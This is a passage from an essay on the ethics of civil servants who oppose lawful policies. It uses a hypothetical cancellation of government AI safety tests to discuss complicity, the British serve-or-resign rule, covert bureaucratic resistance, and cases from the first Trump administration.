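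Suppose the White House decides to end the government's safety tests of new AI models, and an official at the federal AI testing center has to draft the technical annex to the order. The annex lists the tests that will stop and the steps staff must take with the software and old results. She thinks the order is a serious mistake, but drafting the annex allows her to define "safety test" so that biological testing continues, and to require staff to archive the software instead of deleting it. Her superiors read and agree to both provisions.

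How bad the wrong is depends on a forecast. If the official believes that the canceled tests had a 1 percent chance of preventing an accident that would kill 1,000 people, canceling them leads to ten more deaths on average. A colleague who thinks the companies would catch most problems anyway might put the chance at 0.1 percent, or one more death on average. Their estimates of the harm differ tenfold, even before they consider the official's part in it.

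Her responsibility is easier to settle. She understands what the annex does, and she would at worst lose her job for refusing, so she can't plead ignorance or compulsion. A programmer who supplied the list of tests because a manager said it was for an inventory would have a much better excuse.

She wrote the clauses that stop the tests, but she also kept the biological tests going. The defense that a colleague would have written the clauses anyway may or may not excuse her, but she still helped stop the tests. As Luban says of this defense, "it would be insane to deny causation." He argues, about a far worse piece of drafting, that the harm a drafter does and the harm she prevents are both real and do not cancel out. Lepora and Goodin also consider whether a contribution can be reversed. The archive matters here because a later government could restart archived tests much sooner than it could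 rebuild deleted ones.

She shares little of the order's purpose, although this too is a matter of degree. If she had long thought half the tests were useless and was glad to see them go, she would share more of it than she might admit. Together, these factors leave her with some blame, but much less than the people who decided on the order. She would be much more to blame if her superiors struck out the narrow definition and the archive and she finished the annex anyway, because she would then have helped to end every test without preventing anything.

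Her reputation may also contribute. Lepora and Goodin use the term "complicity by consorting" for keeping company with wrongdoers in a way that looks like approval, and they count this as complicity only if it helps the wrongdoing. Her reputation does help if other agencies accept the order because a respected scientist wrote the annex.

Suppose she was right to draft it. Luban, using Williams's phrase, says that acting for the best can still leave a "moral remainder", a wrong that persists although the decision was correct. Here, the public has lost a protection and she helped to remove it. Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may owe reparations. She might make them by recording her objection, describing her role truthfully if Congress asks, and helping to rebuild the tests when someone wants them back. Feeling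 terrible is not enough. Walzer is wary of politicians who tell everyone how much they suffer over hard choices, because they decide for themselves how much suffering is enough. Feeling the remainder is still useful, because an official who drafts a fifth annex of this kind without feeling it may have begun to forget in the way that Arendt described.

### From atrocity to AI policy

Arendt was writing about mass murder, while the annex concerns software tests. She said most of her argument applied to totalitarian government, which she distinguished even from ordinary dictatorship. In Nazi Germany every public job, down to sports journalism, required acceptance of the ruling principles, so only people who left public life altogether could avoid being implicated. Criminal orders were the norm there, whereas under a constitutional government they stand out, and an official can refuse one and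 carry on with the rest of the job.

Arendt's idea that obedience is support also gives officials in a democracy a reason to comply. She writes that a person who obeys the laws of the land supports its constitution. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who drops a test on a lawful instruction supports the particular policy but also, unlike an official serving Hitler in 1942, the principle that elected governments set policy.

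Luban sees "no moral equivalence" between today's demagogues and Hitler. Newland (2021), a former Justice Department lawyer under Trump, agrees but considers the questions about staying or resigning universal. Luban argues that if officials could do real good by staying even under the Nazis, then staying under a milder government cannot always be self-deception. But a duty to quit a murderous regime is little evidence of a duty to quit an agency that has canceled some tests.

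Even Luban's inference has gaps. A milder government does not always allow more dissent in a given office. He mentions a US government tax lawyer who was fired immediately after telling the Reagan administration that it would be illegal to let religious universities that discriminated by race keep their tax exemption. Leaving is also more useful in a free country, where a former official can publish, advise legislators or work for an outside group.

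Other parts of the case for leaving do not depend on atrocity. People in any organization can come to share their colleagues' sense of what is normal. Thompson's examples include an oil spill and a banking crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that Walzer's 1973 cases fall well short of the near-catastrophe he later required before a leader could override deep moral constraints.

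A safety-minded official might defend the comparison by arguing that AI could kill more people than most atrocities have. The size of the possible harm does affect how bad the wrong is, and an official with good grounds to think that canceling a test makes a catastrophe likely has a serious reason to refuse. But a government that cancels it because it thinks the danger is small, or that companies can do the testing better, is not trying to hurt anyone and may turn out to be right, whereas people could know that persecuting Jews was wrong without a forecast.

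The argument for refusal is much stronger when the government asks for a lie. If a manager tells an evaluator to report that a model passed a test it failed, the report is wrong even if the model turns out to be harmless, and winning an election does not entitle a government to order it. The evaluator should refuse, and should leave if signing such reports becomes a condition of the job. An evaluator who only thinks the new priorities are mistaken has no such duty, though she may decide she could do more good elsewhere.

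## The Westminster rule: serve or resign

British civil servants who think a lawful policy is mistaken must give honest advice, however unwelcome, before the minister decides. Afterwards they must carry out the decision as well as they can, or resign. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) quotes how Theresa May put it when she was prime minister: "I want your advice, I want the options. Then politicians make the decisions."

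### Why the minister decides

The democratic argument for the rule is based on accountability to voters. Voters choose a Parliament, Parliament sustains a government, and ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do. Voters can neither elect civil servants nor vote them out. If an evaluator could block a minister's decision to end a safety test, an unelected official would be overruling a minister who is accountable to voters through Parliament.

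Expertise changes this less than experts may think. The decision to end the test depends partly on how likely a model is to escape human control, which an evaluator may know much better than the minister. But it also depends on how much risk the country should accept in return for faster growth or a lead over China, and the evaluator has no special knowledge of that.

The rule also protects governments that a safety-minded official would like. If the next government wants to restore the tests, it will need good work even from the half of the staff who have come to think them a waste of money. A government that expects obstruction has a strong reason to fill senior posts with its own supporters, whom its successor would then want to remove. Britain's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* therefore requires officials to serve the administration of the day "whatever its political complexion."

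One objection is that few people vote on anything as specific as AI testing. Labour won its 2024 landslide with about a third of the vote, so even a large majority in Parliament is weak evidence that the public wants a particular policy. This undermines the claim that voters chose the policy, but they can still remove the minister responsible for it.

### From Ponting to the Civil Service Code

The best-known statement of the rule followed a leak by Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official. He sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* during the Falklands War because he thought ministers were misleading Parliament. The government prosecuted him under the Official Secrets Act. Civil Service World's *From the editor* recounts that the judge told the jury that "the public interest is what the government of the day says it is," but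 the jury acquitted Ponting.

Robert Armstrong, the head of the civil service, responded in February 1985 with the Armstrong Memorandum, printed in full in Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. It states that the civil service has no constitutional responsibility separate from the elected government's. Officials breach their duty if they withhold relevant information, give less than their best advice, or delay a decision because they disagree with it. Once the minister has decided, they must carry out the decision with "precisely the same energy and good will" whether they agree or not.

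Armstrong made a small allowance for conscience. Officials were not to refuse a task merely because it conflicted with their political opinions, but they could consider declining if it raised "a fundamental issue of conscience." They then had to consult a superior or, as a last resort, the permanent secretary, the career official who runs a department. If that did not resolve the matter, they had to carry out the instruction or resign. In either case, they had to keep the government's secrets.

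The current rules are in *The Civil Service code* (2015), which forms part of each official's contract. Officials who think an instruction conflicts with the Code can raise it with a manager or a nominated adviser in the department, then with the independent Civil Service Commission, which can make recommendations. If the matter is still unresolved and they feel they cannot carry out the instruction, they "will have to resign."

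This route is narrower than it looks, since a lawful policy does not breach the Code merely because an official thinks it disastrous. A British evaluator whose minister cancelled a test would have little basis for a complaint to the Commission. But an evaluator told to report a failed test as a pass would have a strong complaint, because the Code forbids officials from knowingly misleading ministers, Parliament or others.

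The law on leaks has also changed since Ponting's trial. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, gave the BBC information about Britain's 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. According to Civil Service World, an employment tribunal found it reasonable for her to believe that disclosing at least some of it was in the public interest. Whistleblowing law can therefore sometimes protect an official who goes straight to the press, a possibility not covered in Armstrong's text.

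### Objecting on the record

A permanent secretary can also object formally without resigning. As the department's accounting officer, the permanent secretary answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a proposal looks improper, unworkable or poor value for money, the permanent secretary can ask the minister for a written order to proceed, called a ministerial direction. The minister then takes responsibility, and the permanent secretary carries out the policy. The public spending watchdog receives the papers, which the department normally publishes.

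In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, permanent secretary at the Home Office, asked for a ministerial direction on the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He thought there was too little evidence that the plan would deter others from coming, so he could not conclude that it was good value for money. The home secretary, Priti Patel, gave the direction. The public learned of Rycroft's objection, but he stayed in his post and carried on with the plan.

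This would help little if a minister cancelled safety testing. The accounting officer's duties concern the use of public money, and ending a program usually saves money, so a permanent secretary who thought the decision reckless might have no grounds to ask for a direction. Junior officials cannot ask for a direction, and their nearest equivalent is a written dissent. In *FDA v Cabinet Office*, the High Court judge Chamberlain (2024) notes that under the civil service's management rules, when a case is urgent and there is no time to resolve a complaint, the official should carry out the instruction, unless it is clearly unlawful, and record the objection and the reasons immediately afterwards.

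### Three resignations

Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned on March 18, 2003, two days before the invasion of Iraq. In her letter, published as *Wilmshurst Resignation Letter* (2005), she wrote that using force without a second United Nations Security Council resolution would be unlawful, and on such a scale would amount to the crime of aggression. She could not continue in a job that included international negotiations on that crime. She did not dispute the Westminster rule, since she accepted that a civil servant's job was to implement decisions and thought that one who did not want to do so had a right to leave.

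The House of Commons approved the war on the day she resigned. Her letter stayed private for two years. The Foreign Office at first refused freedom of information requests for it, but released most of the text in March 2005, after *The Guardian* printed parts of it. Channel 4 News obtained the missing passage, which showed that the attorney general had changed his view of the war's legality shortly before the invasion. The foreign secretary told Parliament that her resignation had been "an honourable course to take", according to Hansard's *Iraq* (2005). Her letter gave critics useful evidence, but too late to affect the decision.

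Ivan Rogers, Britain's ambassador to the European Union, resigned on January 3, 2017, before talks on Britain's exit had begun. His stated reason was that he was due to leave that October and it made no sense to change ambassadors in the middle of negotiations. But his farewell email also urged his staff to keep challenging "ill-founded arguments and muddled thinking", as Foster (2017) reports in *Sir Ivan Rogers*.

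Rogers had given the candid advice that the rule demands, and it had caused him trouble. He told a parliamentary committee (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2017) that he had written a confidential letter to the prime minister the previous October, reporting that senior people in Brussels expected a trade deal to take until the early to mid-2020s to negotiate and ratify. Somebody leaked this to the BBC two months later, and Rogers denied that it was him. After he resigned, the Brexit campaigner Nigel Farage called for a "complete clear out" of the Foreign Office, while a former head of the Treasury complained that the government was destroying its expertise on Europe. Tim Barrow, a former ambassador to Moscow, replaced Rogers, and Brexit went ahead. The two sides reached a trade agreement in December 2020, slightly earlier than the forecast Rogers had passed on, but his warning was reasonable.

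Jonathan Jones, the government's most senior legal official, resigned in September 2020 over the Internal Market Bill. The bill would have let ministers override parts of the treaty under which Britain had left the European Union, and one minister admitted that this would break international law "in a limited and specific way." In Civil Service World's *'The damage is done'*, Jones says he had made it "pretty clear" to ministers beforehand that he would have to go if they went ahead with it.

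The government dropped the offending clauses on December 8, the day after Jones's notice period ended. It is unclear how much his resignation contributed to that decision. The House of Lords had already voted to remove the clauses in November, and ministers gave them up after talks with the European Commission. The resignation did draw attention to the breach, and Jones says thousands of people wrote to him, including serving judges.

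Wilmshurst and Jones both had jobs that required them to stand behind the government's legal position. In AI, their closer equivalent would be an official who, after the tests have stopped, has to assure foreign governments that American models are safe, rather than an ordinary tester.

### The Rwanda ruling

The attorney general defended the Internal Market Bill by saying that Parliament could pass laws that broke a treaty. Jones agreed, but said in *Jonathan Jones* (Prospect, 2021) that Britain would still be in breach of the treaty. The same dispute reached the High Court over deportations to Rwanda. A 2024 act let ministers decide whether to obey an interim order from the European Court of Human Rights against deporting someone there. Government guidance then required civil servants to carry out the deportation if a minister chose to ignore such an order.

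The FDA, the senior civil servants' union, challenged the guidance in court. It said that ministers had left its members in "an impossible position," but that it did not object to the policy itself, which was a matter for Parliament. The Code required officials to comply with the law, and the union argued that this included international law.

Chamberlain rejected the claim on July 5, 2024, although he accepted much of the union's argument. He found that ignoring the European court would clearly breach international law, and that "the law" in the Code normally includes international law. But Parliament had given the choice to ministers, and letting officials refuse to carry out a minister's lawful decision would defeat Parliament's intention.

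His ruling also clarified what "lawful" means in the Westminster rule. If government lawyers say only that a policy might be illegal, the minister may take that risk and officials must carry out the policy. If an instruction is clearly contrary to domestic law, officials must refuse it, and they do not have to resign first. No official had to act on the ruling over Rwanda, because the government had lost an election the day before and the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, had promised to scrap the plan.

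### The reply over Gaza

Starmer's government itself soon relied on the rule. On May 16, 2025, more than 300 Foreign Office staff wrote to the foreign secretary about arms sales to Israel and possible British complicity in breaches of international law in Gaza. It was at least the fourth such letter since late 2023. The department's two most senior officials replied that anyone who disagreed profoundly could resign, and called this "an honourable course", according to the BBC's *Foreign Office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree over Gaza*. They described "the bargain at the heart of the British Civil Service" as delivering the government's policies wholeheartedly, within the law and the Code.

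One signatory said the reply had caused outrage, and PCS, a civil service union, demanded a meeting about its members' risk of criminal liability (Morning Star, 2025). Mark Smith, who had resigned from the Foreign Office in 2024 over the arms sales, told the BBC that he had used every internal procedure and been "completely ignored."

The department's reply stated the rule fairly. It also pointed to regular listening sessions and a board it had set up to hear challenges. The government had suspended about 30 of roughly 350 arms export licenses in September 2024, two months after staff raised concerns, though the timing does not show that the concerns caused the suspensions. The rule entitles officials to a hearing, but not to the outcome they want. Still, telling staff that they may resign does not answer a legal concern they have raised four times.

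### What the rule takes for granted

The rule is a bargain that ministers must also keep. In *Permanent Civil Servants and temporary politicians*, Armstrong (1970), an earlier head of the civil service and not the memorandum's author, argued that a permanent service could work for changing governments only under certain conditions, one being that each government should see itself as elected to look after the whole community. The 1985 memorandum contains almost nothing about what ministers owe in return, although Margaret Thatcher, presenting it to Parliament, said officials who followed it were entitled to ministers' "trust, respect and support."

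Candid advice also depends on job security. An official who can lose her job over an awkward memo has a strong reason not to write it, and many American officials now have weaker protection than the rule assumes. Without that protection, officials who are meant to advise and then serve or resign can be fired for disagreeing, and the minister loses the warnings needed to make an informed decision.

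The rule also assumes that somebody can say with authority what is lawful. In Britain the government's lawyers usually do this, and Wilmshurst's letter shows how quickly their official view can change. In the United States, Congress can require an agency by law to run a test. If it has, an order to stop the test may be unlawful, so the evaluator should check for such a law before deciding whether to obey.

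### If the government lawfully ends safety testing

Suppose no law requires the tests, the minister has read the evaluator's evidence, and the minister ends them to help companies move faster. The evaluator's duty under the Westminster rule is fairly clear. She should already have explained in writing what the tests had found, what the country would lose without them and how sure she was. She should then close the testing program competently. She may recommend archiving the software, but she may not hide a copy, stall the closure or brief a journalist. If she cannot do this with good will, she should resign.

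She might reply that the rule relies on voters being able to correct mistakes, and that they cannot correct a catastrophe. This objection is serious, because a new government can restart a housing program that the last one cut, but it cannot undo the release of a deadly pathogen. But the catastrophe is a forecast, and the minister may have good reasons to doubt it. Officials who work on defense or pandemics could make the same argument against many budget cuts. If a sincere fear of disaster entitled all of them to overrule ministers, elected governments would have the least control over the decisions that matter most. The size of the danger does not give her the minister's authority, but it is a good reason to press her warning harder, take it to more senior people, and perhaps resign over it.

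If she resigned under the British rule, she would still be bound by the Code's ban on disclosing official information without permission. She could say publicly that ending the tests was reckless, but unless whistleblowing law protected her, she could not reveal the unpublished result that had convinced her.

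## The case for covert resistance

Armstrong's memorandum told British officials not to delay a decision because they disagreed with it. Officials sometimes do so anyway, and some believe they are right. The public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary calls this "guerrilla government", her term for public servants who work against their superiors' wishes, usually in secret. She first dealt with it at 28, as a manager in a state environmental agency. Her boss ordered her to fire her most creative employee, who was leaking data and secretly working with environmental groups. Weeks into Trump's first term, she predicted that his treatment of government experts would produce more guerrilla government. In the University of Kansas' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017), she said people are more likely to say "watch me" when leaders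 suppress professionals.

### From open objection to deception

Shortly after the 2016 election, the law professor Jennifer Nou listed open and hidden ways in which American civil servants had defied their superiors. She called the list, published in *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below*, "descriptive, not prescriptive". In *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Ingber uses "resistance" for anything inside the executive branch that slows the branch down, and asks when the law permits such resistance. She divides these acts into those the law requires, those within an official's authority, those that are unauthorized but legal, and those that are illegal.

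How an act of resistance should be classified depends partly on the official's reason for it. An official who refuses to change a report because the change would falsify it is doing what the law requires. Refusing because they disagree with the policy is unauthorized, and they may lose their job for it, but it is not a crime.

A written objection is the most open method, and officials have the authority to make one even if they merely dislike the policy. The State Department has a formal channel for this, which diplomats used in 2016 to oppose Obama's policy in Syria.

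Insisting on proper procedure is also open and lawful. In June 2017 Trump wanted quick tariffs on steel. The White House staff secretary, Rob Porter, pointed out that the law required consulting the defense secretary, James Mattis, who then ordered a formal study before giving his advice. Pfiffner (2022), in *President Trump and the Shallow State*, counts this as an effective delay, although Trump imposed the tariffs the following March. The method becomes deceptive if an official invents the requirement.

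Deliberately slow work is harder to judge, because a superior often cannot tell whether an official is stalling or overworked. Nou quotes a nutrition official under Reagan who did "what was technically required" but would not argue for the administration's policies, which is barely resistance. But an official who misses a deadline on purpose and blames the workload is deceiving a superior. This is rarely a crime, but an agency can discipline or dismiss the official for it.

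Leaking may be legal or criminal, depending on what the official discloses and to whom. American whistleblower law protects federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It does not protect those who give classified information to a journalist, and they can go to prison for it. An AI evaluator's test results may also contain a company's trade secrets, which it is a crime for a federal employee to disclose without authorization.

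Outright deception includes lying to superiors, falsifying results and hiding records. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in government business, or to willfully and unlawfully conceal or destroy official records.

Whether an act is lawful therefore does not depend on whether it is hidden. An evaluator may lawfully go to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, without telling her manager. She can lose her job for refusing a lawful assignment, even if she refuses openly.

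### The argument for acting in secret

O'Leary found that officials tend to turn to guerrilla tactics when they have few ways to object internally, when objecting openly looks riskier than acting secretly, when the issue involves their deepest values, or when they think leaving would hurt the policy they care about. The evaluator whose loss-of-control test was canceled might meet all of these conditions. They explain why she would act in secret, but don't show that doing so would be right.

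Defenders of covert resistance argue that officials swear an oath to the Constitution, not the president. They can also point to cases that most people now admire. Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese consul in Lithuania in 1940, defied his government's instructions by issuing thousands of visas to Jewish refugees. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, secretly helped the *Washington Post* report on Watergate. Four scientists whom O'Leary studied, three federal and one from Nevada, campaigned behind the scenes for a law to reserve water for the state's wetlands while their superiors testified against it. Congress passed the law and Nevada's voters gave their approval in a referendum, so the scientists arguably understood the public's wishes better than their superiors did.

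Another argument rests on unequal stakes. Suppose that delaying a policy for a month does 1 unit of harm if the policy is sound, but prevents 20 units if it is a disaster. Delay is then worthwhile on average if the chance of disaster exceeds about 5 percent. An official who fears a catastrophe from AI will often think the chance is higher than that.

But every official can make this calculation. If ten officials handle each policy, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a sound policy for a disaster and delaying it, about 65 percent of sound policies will be delayed. Officials also won't all share the evaluator's aims. Ingber mentions reports that border agents defied court orders in 2017 to enforce Trump's travel ban, and she notes that internal constraints hindered Obama's attempt to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay.

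Secrecy also prevents correction. A manager can answer an open objection, overrule it or change course. If an official secretly delays a policy, the manager can do none of these, and voters who dislike the result will blame the wrong people. Secrecy is especially damaging in a testing office, whose results are useful only if others believe them. If superiors discover that an evaluator distorted one comparison to make a policy fail, they have good reason to doubt her next warning, even if it is true.

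Ingber argues that covert resistance is also weaker than its supporters and opponents think. Superiors can reassign an official's work or stop inviting them to meetings. A leak changes policy only if the public cares about it. Most leaks come from the White House and other senior officials, but junior leakers face harsher punishment. Colleagues may also disapprove. The career officials Golden interviewed about the Reagan years generally considered leaks and sabotage improper.

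Sugihara had no court or legislature that could have helped the refugees in time. An evaluator whose test program has lawfully ended can still object in writing, go to an inspector general, or resign and speak publicly. As long as she has those options, secret obstruction is very hard to justify, even if she is right about the danger.

### Gary Cohn and the letter

In early September 2017, a draft letter ending the US free trade agreement with South Korea reached President Trump's desk. Gary Cohn, his chief economic adviser, thought that ending the agreement would harm national security and that Trump would sign the letter if he saw it. Cohn quietly took the letter from the desk, according to the journalist Bob Woodward's book *Fear* (2018).

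As Pfiffner retells the story, this delayed the decision only until Trump raised the subject again. After a formal meeting, Trump still wanted to withdraw, and Cohn and Porter ignored an order to prepare another letter. Mattis eventually talked him out of withdrawing, and the two countries signed a revised version of the agreement in September 2018. Cohn's act probably mattered, since a signed letter would have been much harder to undo, but it mainly gave Mattis time to win the argument openly.

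Similar tricks had mixed results. Cohn and Porter also stalled a notice of withdrawal from the North American trade agreement, which Trump later renegotiated. In April 2017 Porter removed a draft statement withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement, but Trump announced the withdrawal less than two months later. The method depended on Trump forgetting about papers he could not see, so it would be of little use against a manager who tracks deadlines.

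Cohn's secret lasted a year, until Woodward's book appeared. Cohn then said the book did not accurately portray his experience in the White House, though Woodward had printed a copy of the letter.

### Miles Taylor's essay

On September 5, 2018, the day after the first reports of Woodward's book, *The New York Times* published an anonymous essay by a senior official. The author wrote that many of Trump's appointees were working "to frustrate parts of his agenda and his worst inclinations" until he left office. Trump tweeted in response, "TREASON?" The author was Miles Taylor, then deputy chief of staff to the homeland security secretary. He left the government in 2019 and identified himself as the author in October 2020, just before the presidential election.

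Taylor stayed anonymous for about two years, but it is hard to identify any policy that the essay stopped. Voters did learn from it that people close to the president distrusted his judgment, which was worth knowing. But it also gave Trump reason to look for disloyal staff, which can only have made quiet obstruction harder. Pfiffner notes that one could argue Taylor should have resigned instead. A signed resignation letter would have shown readers who was making the accusation and helped them judge how much he had seen.

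Cohn and Taylor were political appointees, whom Trump could already dismiss at will. Pfiffner argues that appointees like them resisted Trump more visibly and effectively than career officials did. The reforms that followed nevertheless weakened career officials' job protections.

### From the "deep state" to the rulebook

Trump and his allies blamed much of this resistance on a "deep state", meaning a hidden network of permanent officials who hold power no matter who wins elections. Two days after Taylor identified himself, The Federalist's *What I Saw Inside The DC Swamp Proved Trump Needs Four More* (2020) called him a "mid-level federal bureaucrat" and cited him as a recent example of resistance by "the administrative state".

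A week before Taylor came forward, Trump signed the order creating Schedule F, the first version of the Schedule Policy/Career job category. James Sherk, a White House adviser, was responsible for drafting it, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *A Conversation with James Sherk, Director of the Center for American Freedom*. President Joe Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before agencies had moved any posts into the new category.

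In *Tales From the Swamp*, Sherk (2022) collected stories from former Trump appointees about career staff who withheld information, worked slowly or refused assignments. In one, health department staff evaded a hiring freeze by changing new employees' start dates with Sharpie pens. In another, about a dozen Labor Department staff said they needed a year to draft a regulation, a pace that Sherk put at less than one line of text per lawyer per day. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published the report, which concluded that Congress should make all federal workers at-will employees.

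Sherk's stories come from one side of these disputes and omit the career staff's explanations. But he concedes that faithful employees were a majority or near-majority in most agencies, and some of his claims have other support. The Education Department later confirmed that appointees had to draft important regulations themselves because career staff would not help constructively. There is weaker evidence for his claim that career civil rights lawyers refused to work on a discrimination case against Yale. The government verified that no career lawyer from the responsible section was listed on the case, but that does not show why.

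Trump revived the job category when he returned to office, and in April 2025 the government proposed detailed rules for it. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025) describes "policy resistance" as a serious threat to democratic self-government. It cites newspaper reports of officials planning to obstruct Trump and academic work on "levers of resistance", a phrase Nou had used in 2016. It also cites a survey that asked well-paid federal employees in the Washington area what they would do if Trump gave them a legal order they considered bad policy. Forty-five percent said they would follow it, and 46 percent said they would do what they thought best. The second answer could mean sabotage, but it could also mean arguing or resigning.

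On April 9 of the same month, Trump signed a memorandum targeting Taylor himself. It ordered agencies to revoke any security clearance Taylor still held and the Department of Homeland Security to review his conduct in government, which Trump suggested might be treason. Trump also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at institutions associated with Taylor, including the University of Pennsylvania. The punishment came more than six years after the essay and affected people who had no part in writing it.

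The final rule followed in February 2026, although 94 percent of the public comments had opposed the proposal. In a section headed "Bureaucratic Resistance Is Evident", *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), credits Sherk's report but denies that it was the main basis for the rule. OPM also complains that somebody leaked a draft to the press on the day it briefed agencies. The leak, perhaps intended to stop the rule, gave OPM another argument for it.

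### Who pays for covert resistance?

Critics of covert resistance say that it harms colleagues who object openly. The final rule gives this claim some support, because it lists open acts as examples of resistance alongside leaks and deliberate delay. One is an administrative judge's email telling her whole agency that she would not help carry out orders she considered illegal. Another is a public letter from more than 1,000 current and former civil servants demanding an appointee's resignation. Once leaders suspect secret obstruction, they can more easily see an honest objection as part of it. According to Just Security's *Bureaucratic Resistance and the Deep State Myth*, the agency that polices federal employees' political activity told them during Trump's first term not to discuss "#Resistance" at work.

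Defenders of covert resistance reply that the backlash would have come anyway, and the dates support them. Sixteen days after Trump took office, and seven months before Cohn removed the letter, Lucas (2017) reported in *Rogue Federal Bureaucrats Threaten Trump's Agenda* that conservatives hoped to reform the civil service. They were already angry about scandals at the veterans' and tax agencies. Poor performance was also a large part of the official case in 2026. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports that Noah Peters, an OPM adviser, told reporters that misconduct and poor performance were "a crisis". OPM also wrote that it would have deferred to the president's judgment about policy resistance even if the evidence had not convinced it. The Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career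 means for the federal workforce* calls the change "a thinly veiled attempt to centralize executive power". If that is right, better behavior by officials would not have prevented the change.

Some version of the reform probably would have happened without Cohn, Taylor or the leakers. But Lucas's article was also about employees who reportedly planned to defy Trump, so even talk of resistance helped reformers from the start. Officials who obstructed in secret made the reform easier to defend and made it harder for their colleagues to argue that career staff carry out lawful decisions even when they dislike them.

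Covert resistance can harm the resister's colleagues. If a manager at the federal AI testing center discovers that an evaluator secretly kept running a canceled test, the manager may start checking everyone's work and stop asking the staff for advice. A colleague who had objected to the cancellation in writing and then complied would lose influence because of covert resistance she had refused to engage in.

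## Did insiders restrain the first Trump administration?

Cohn and Taylor resisted in secret, but several other officials in Trump's first term refused more openly. The open refusals are a better test of the claim that staying moderates a government, because official investigators later interviewed many of the people involved, and lying to those investigators is a crime.

### The order to remove Robert Mueller

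In May 2017 the Justice Department appointed Robert Mueller, a former FBI director, as special counsel to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election. A month later Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have the deputy attorney general remove Mueller over alleged conflicts of interest. PBS reports that McGahn decided he would rather resign than risk another "Saturday Night Massacre". On that night in 1973, Richard Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy left rather than do it, and the next official in line carried out the order.

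McGahn was less defiant with Trump than this suggests. By his own account, he got off the phone by letting Trump think he would make the call. Colleagues then talked him out of resigning. He had not told Trump that he planned to quit, and Trump did not follow up when they next spoke, according to CBS News' *McGahn, wary of "Saturday Night Massacre," refused Trump order to fire Mueller*. As with Cohn and the trade letter, the refusal worked partly because Trump let the matter drop. McGahn was firmer in early 2018, when the press reported the story and he refused to deny it despite pressure from Trump. Trump maintained that he had never told McGahn to fire Mueller.

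Trump also asked his former campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, to tell Attorney General Jeff Sessions to limit the investigation to future elections. Lewandowski passed the job to a White House official, who did not do it either. Mueller concluded that Trump's attempts to influence the investigation mostly failed, "largely because the persons who surrounded the President declined to carry out orders."

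This is strong evidence that insiders made a difference, and the result lasted, since Mueller finished his work in March 2019. But it concerns a narrow set of orders. Anchorage Daily News' *President was protected by aides' refusal to carry out orders* (2019) notes that Trump's advisers rarely challenged him and often willingly did his bidding. They explicitly refused when he pushed them to the brink of committing crimes.

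### Mattis and Syria

Military orders are harder to refuse, because the president commands the armed forces and most such orders are lawful. After a chemical attack in Syria in April 2017, Trump told his defense secretary, James Mattis, that he wanted to kill the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. According to Woodward's *Fear*, Mattis agreed on the phone, then told an aide they would do something much more measured. The United States fired missiles at a single airfield. Mattis dismissed the book as fiction and Trump at first denied the story, but in 2020 Trump said he had wanted to kill Assad and Mattis had opposed it.

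Mattis had less success in December 2018, when Trump announced that all of the roughly 2,000 American troops in Syria would leave. Mattis went to the White House to change Trump's mind, failed, and resigned the same day. He wrote in his resignation letter that Trump had the right to "a Secretary of Defense whose views are better aligned with yours." Brett McGurk, the envoy to the coalition fighting the Islamic State, also resigned within days. Kathleen Clark quotes him telling colleagues that he could not carry out his new instructions "and maintain my integrity."

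Two months later the White House agreed to leave several hundred troops in Syria. Trump ordered another withdrawal in October 2019 and again left several hundred behind. The resignations may have helped, but Republican senators and allied governments were also lobbying to keep troops there. Officials also hid the troop count from the president. James Jeffrey, who took over McGurk's role, told the news site Defense One in 2020 that his team had played "shell games" to keep leaders from knowing the number, which was well above what Trump had agreed to. If the policy became more moderate, this was partly because officials misled an elected president about a lawful decision, which is hard to defend as restraint.

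### Milley in 2020

On June 1, 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump wanted to send active-duty troops into American cities. Defense Secretary Mark Esper, Mattis's successor, argued against it, as did General Mark Milley, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was the president's senior military adviser but commanded no troops. That evening Milley walked with Trump across a square near the White House that police had just forcibly cleared of protesters. He was in uniform, which made the army look like part of a political event, and he publicly apologized ten days later.

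Milley drafted a resignation letter accusing Trump of doing great and irreparable harm to the country. He never sent it and decided instead to stay and fight from inside. Trump did not invoke the Insurrection Act, which would have let him use the troops against the protesters, and the soldiers waiting outside Washington went home. Esper had said at a press conference that he opposed using the act, and Trump fired him that November.

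Two days after Esper's dismissal, Milley received a signed order to withdraw all troops from Afghanistan by mid-January. Two Trump loyalists had drafted it without the usual review. Milley went to the White House with the new acting defense secretary to ask where it had come from, and learned that the national security adviser had not known about it. Trump dropped the order and cut the force to 2,500 instead. Milley resisted only by asking whether the order was genuine, but this changed the outcome because the other senior advisers also objected once they saw it.

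Neither result was permanent. Joe Biden withdrew the remaining troops from Afghanistan in 2021. In June 2025 Trump, back in office, sent about 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids, though he relied on a different law.

### The Ukraine complaint

In a phone call in July 2019, Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Biden, then his likely election opponent, while the White House was holding back military aid to Ukraine. A CIA officer who learned of the call had not been given an order he could refuse, so he could only report what he had learned, and he had to try more than once.

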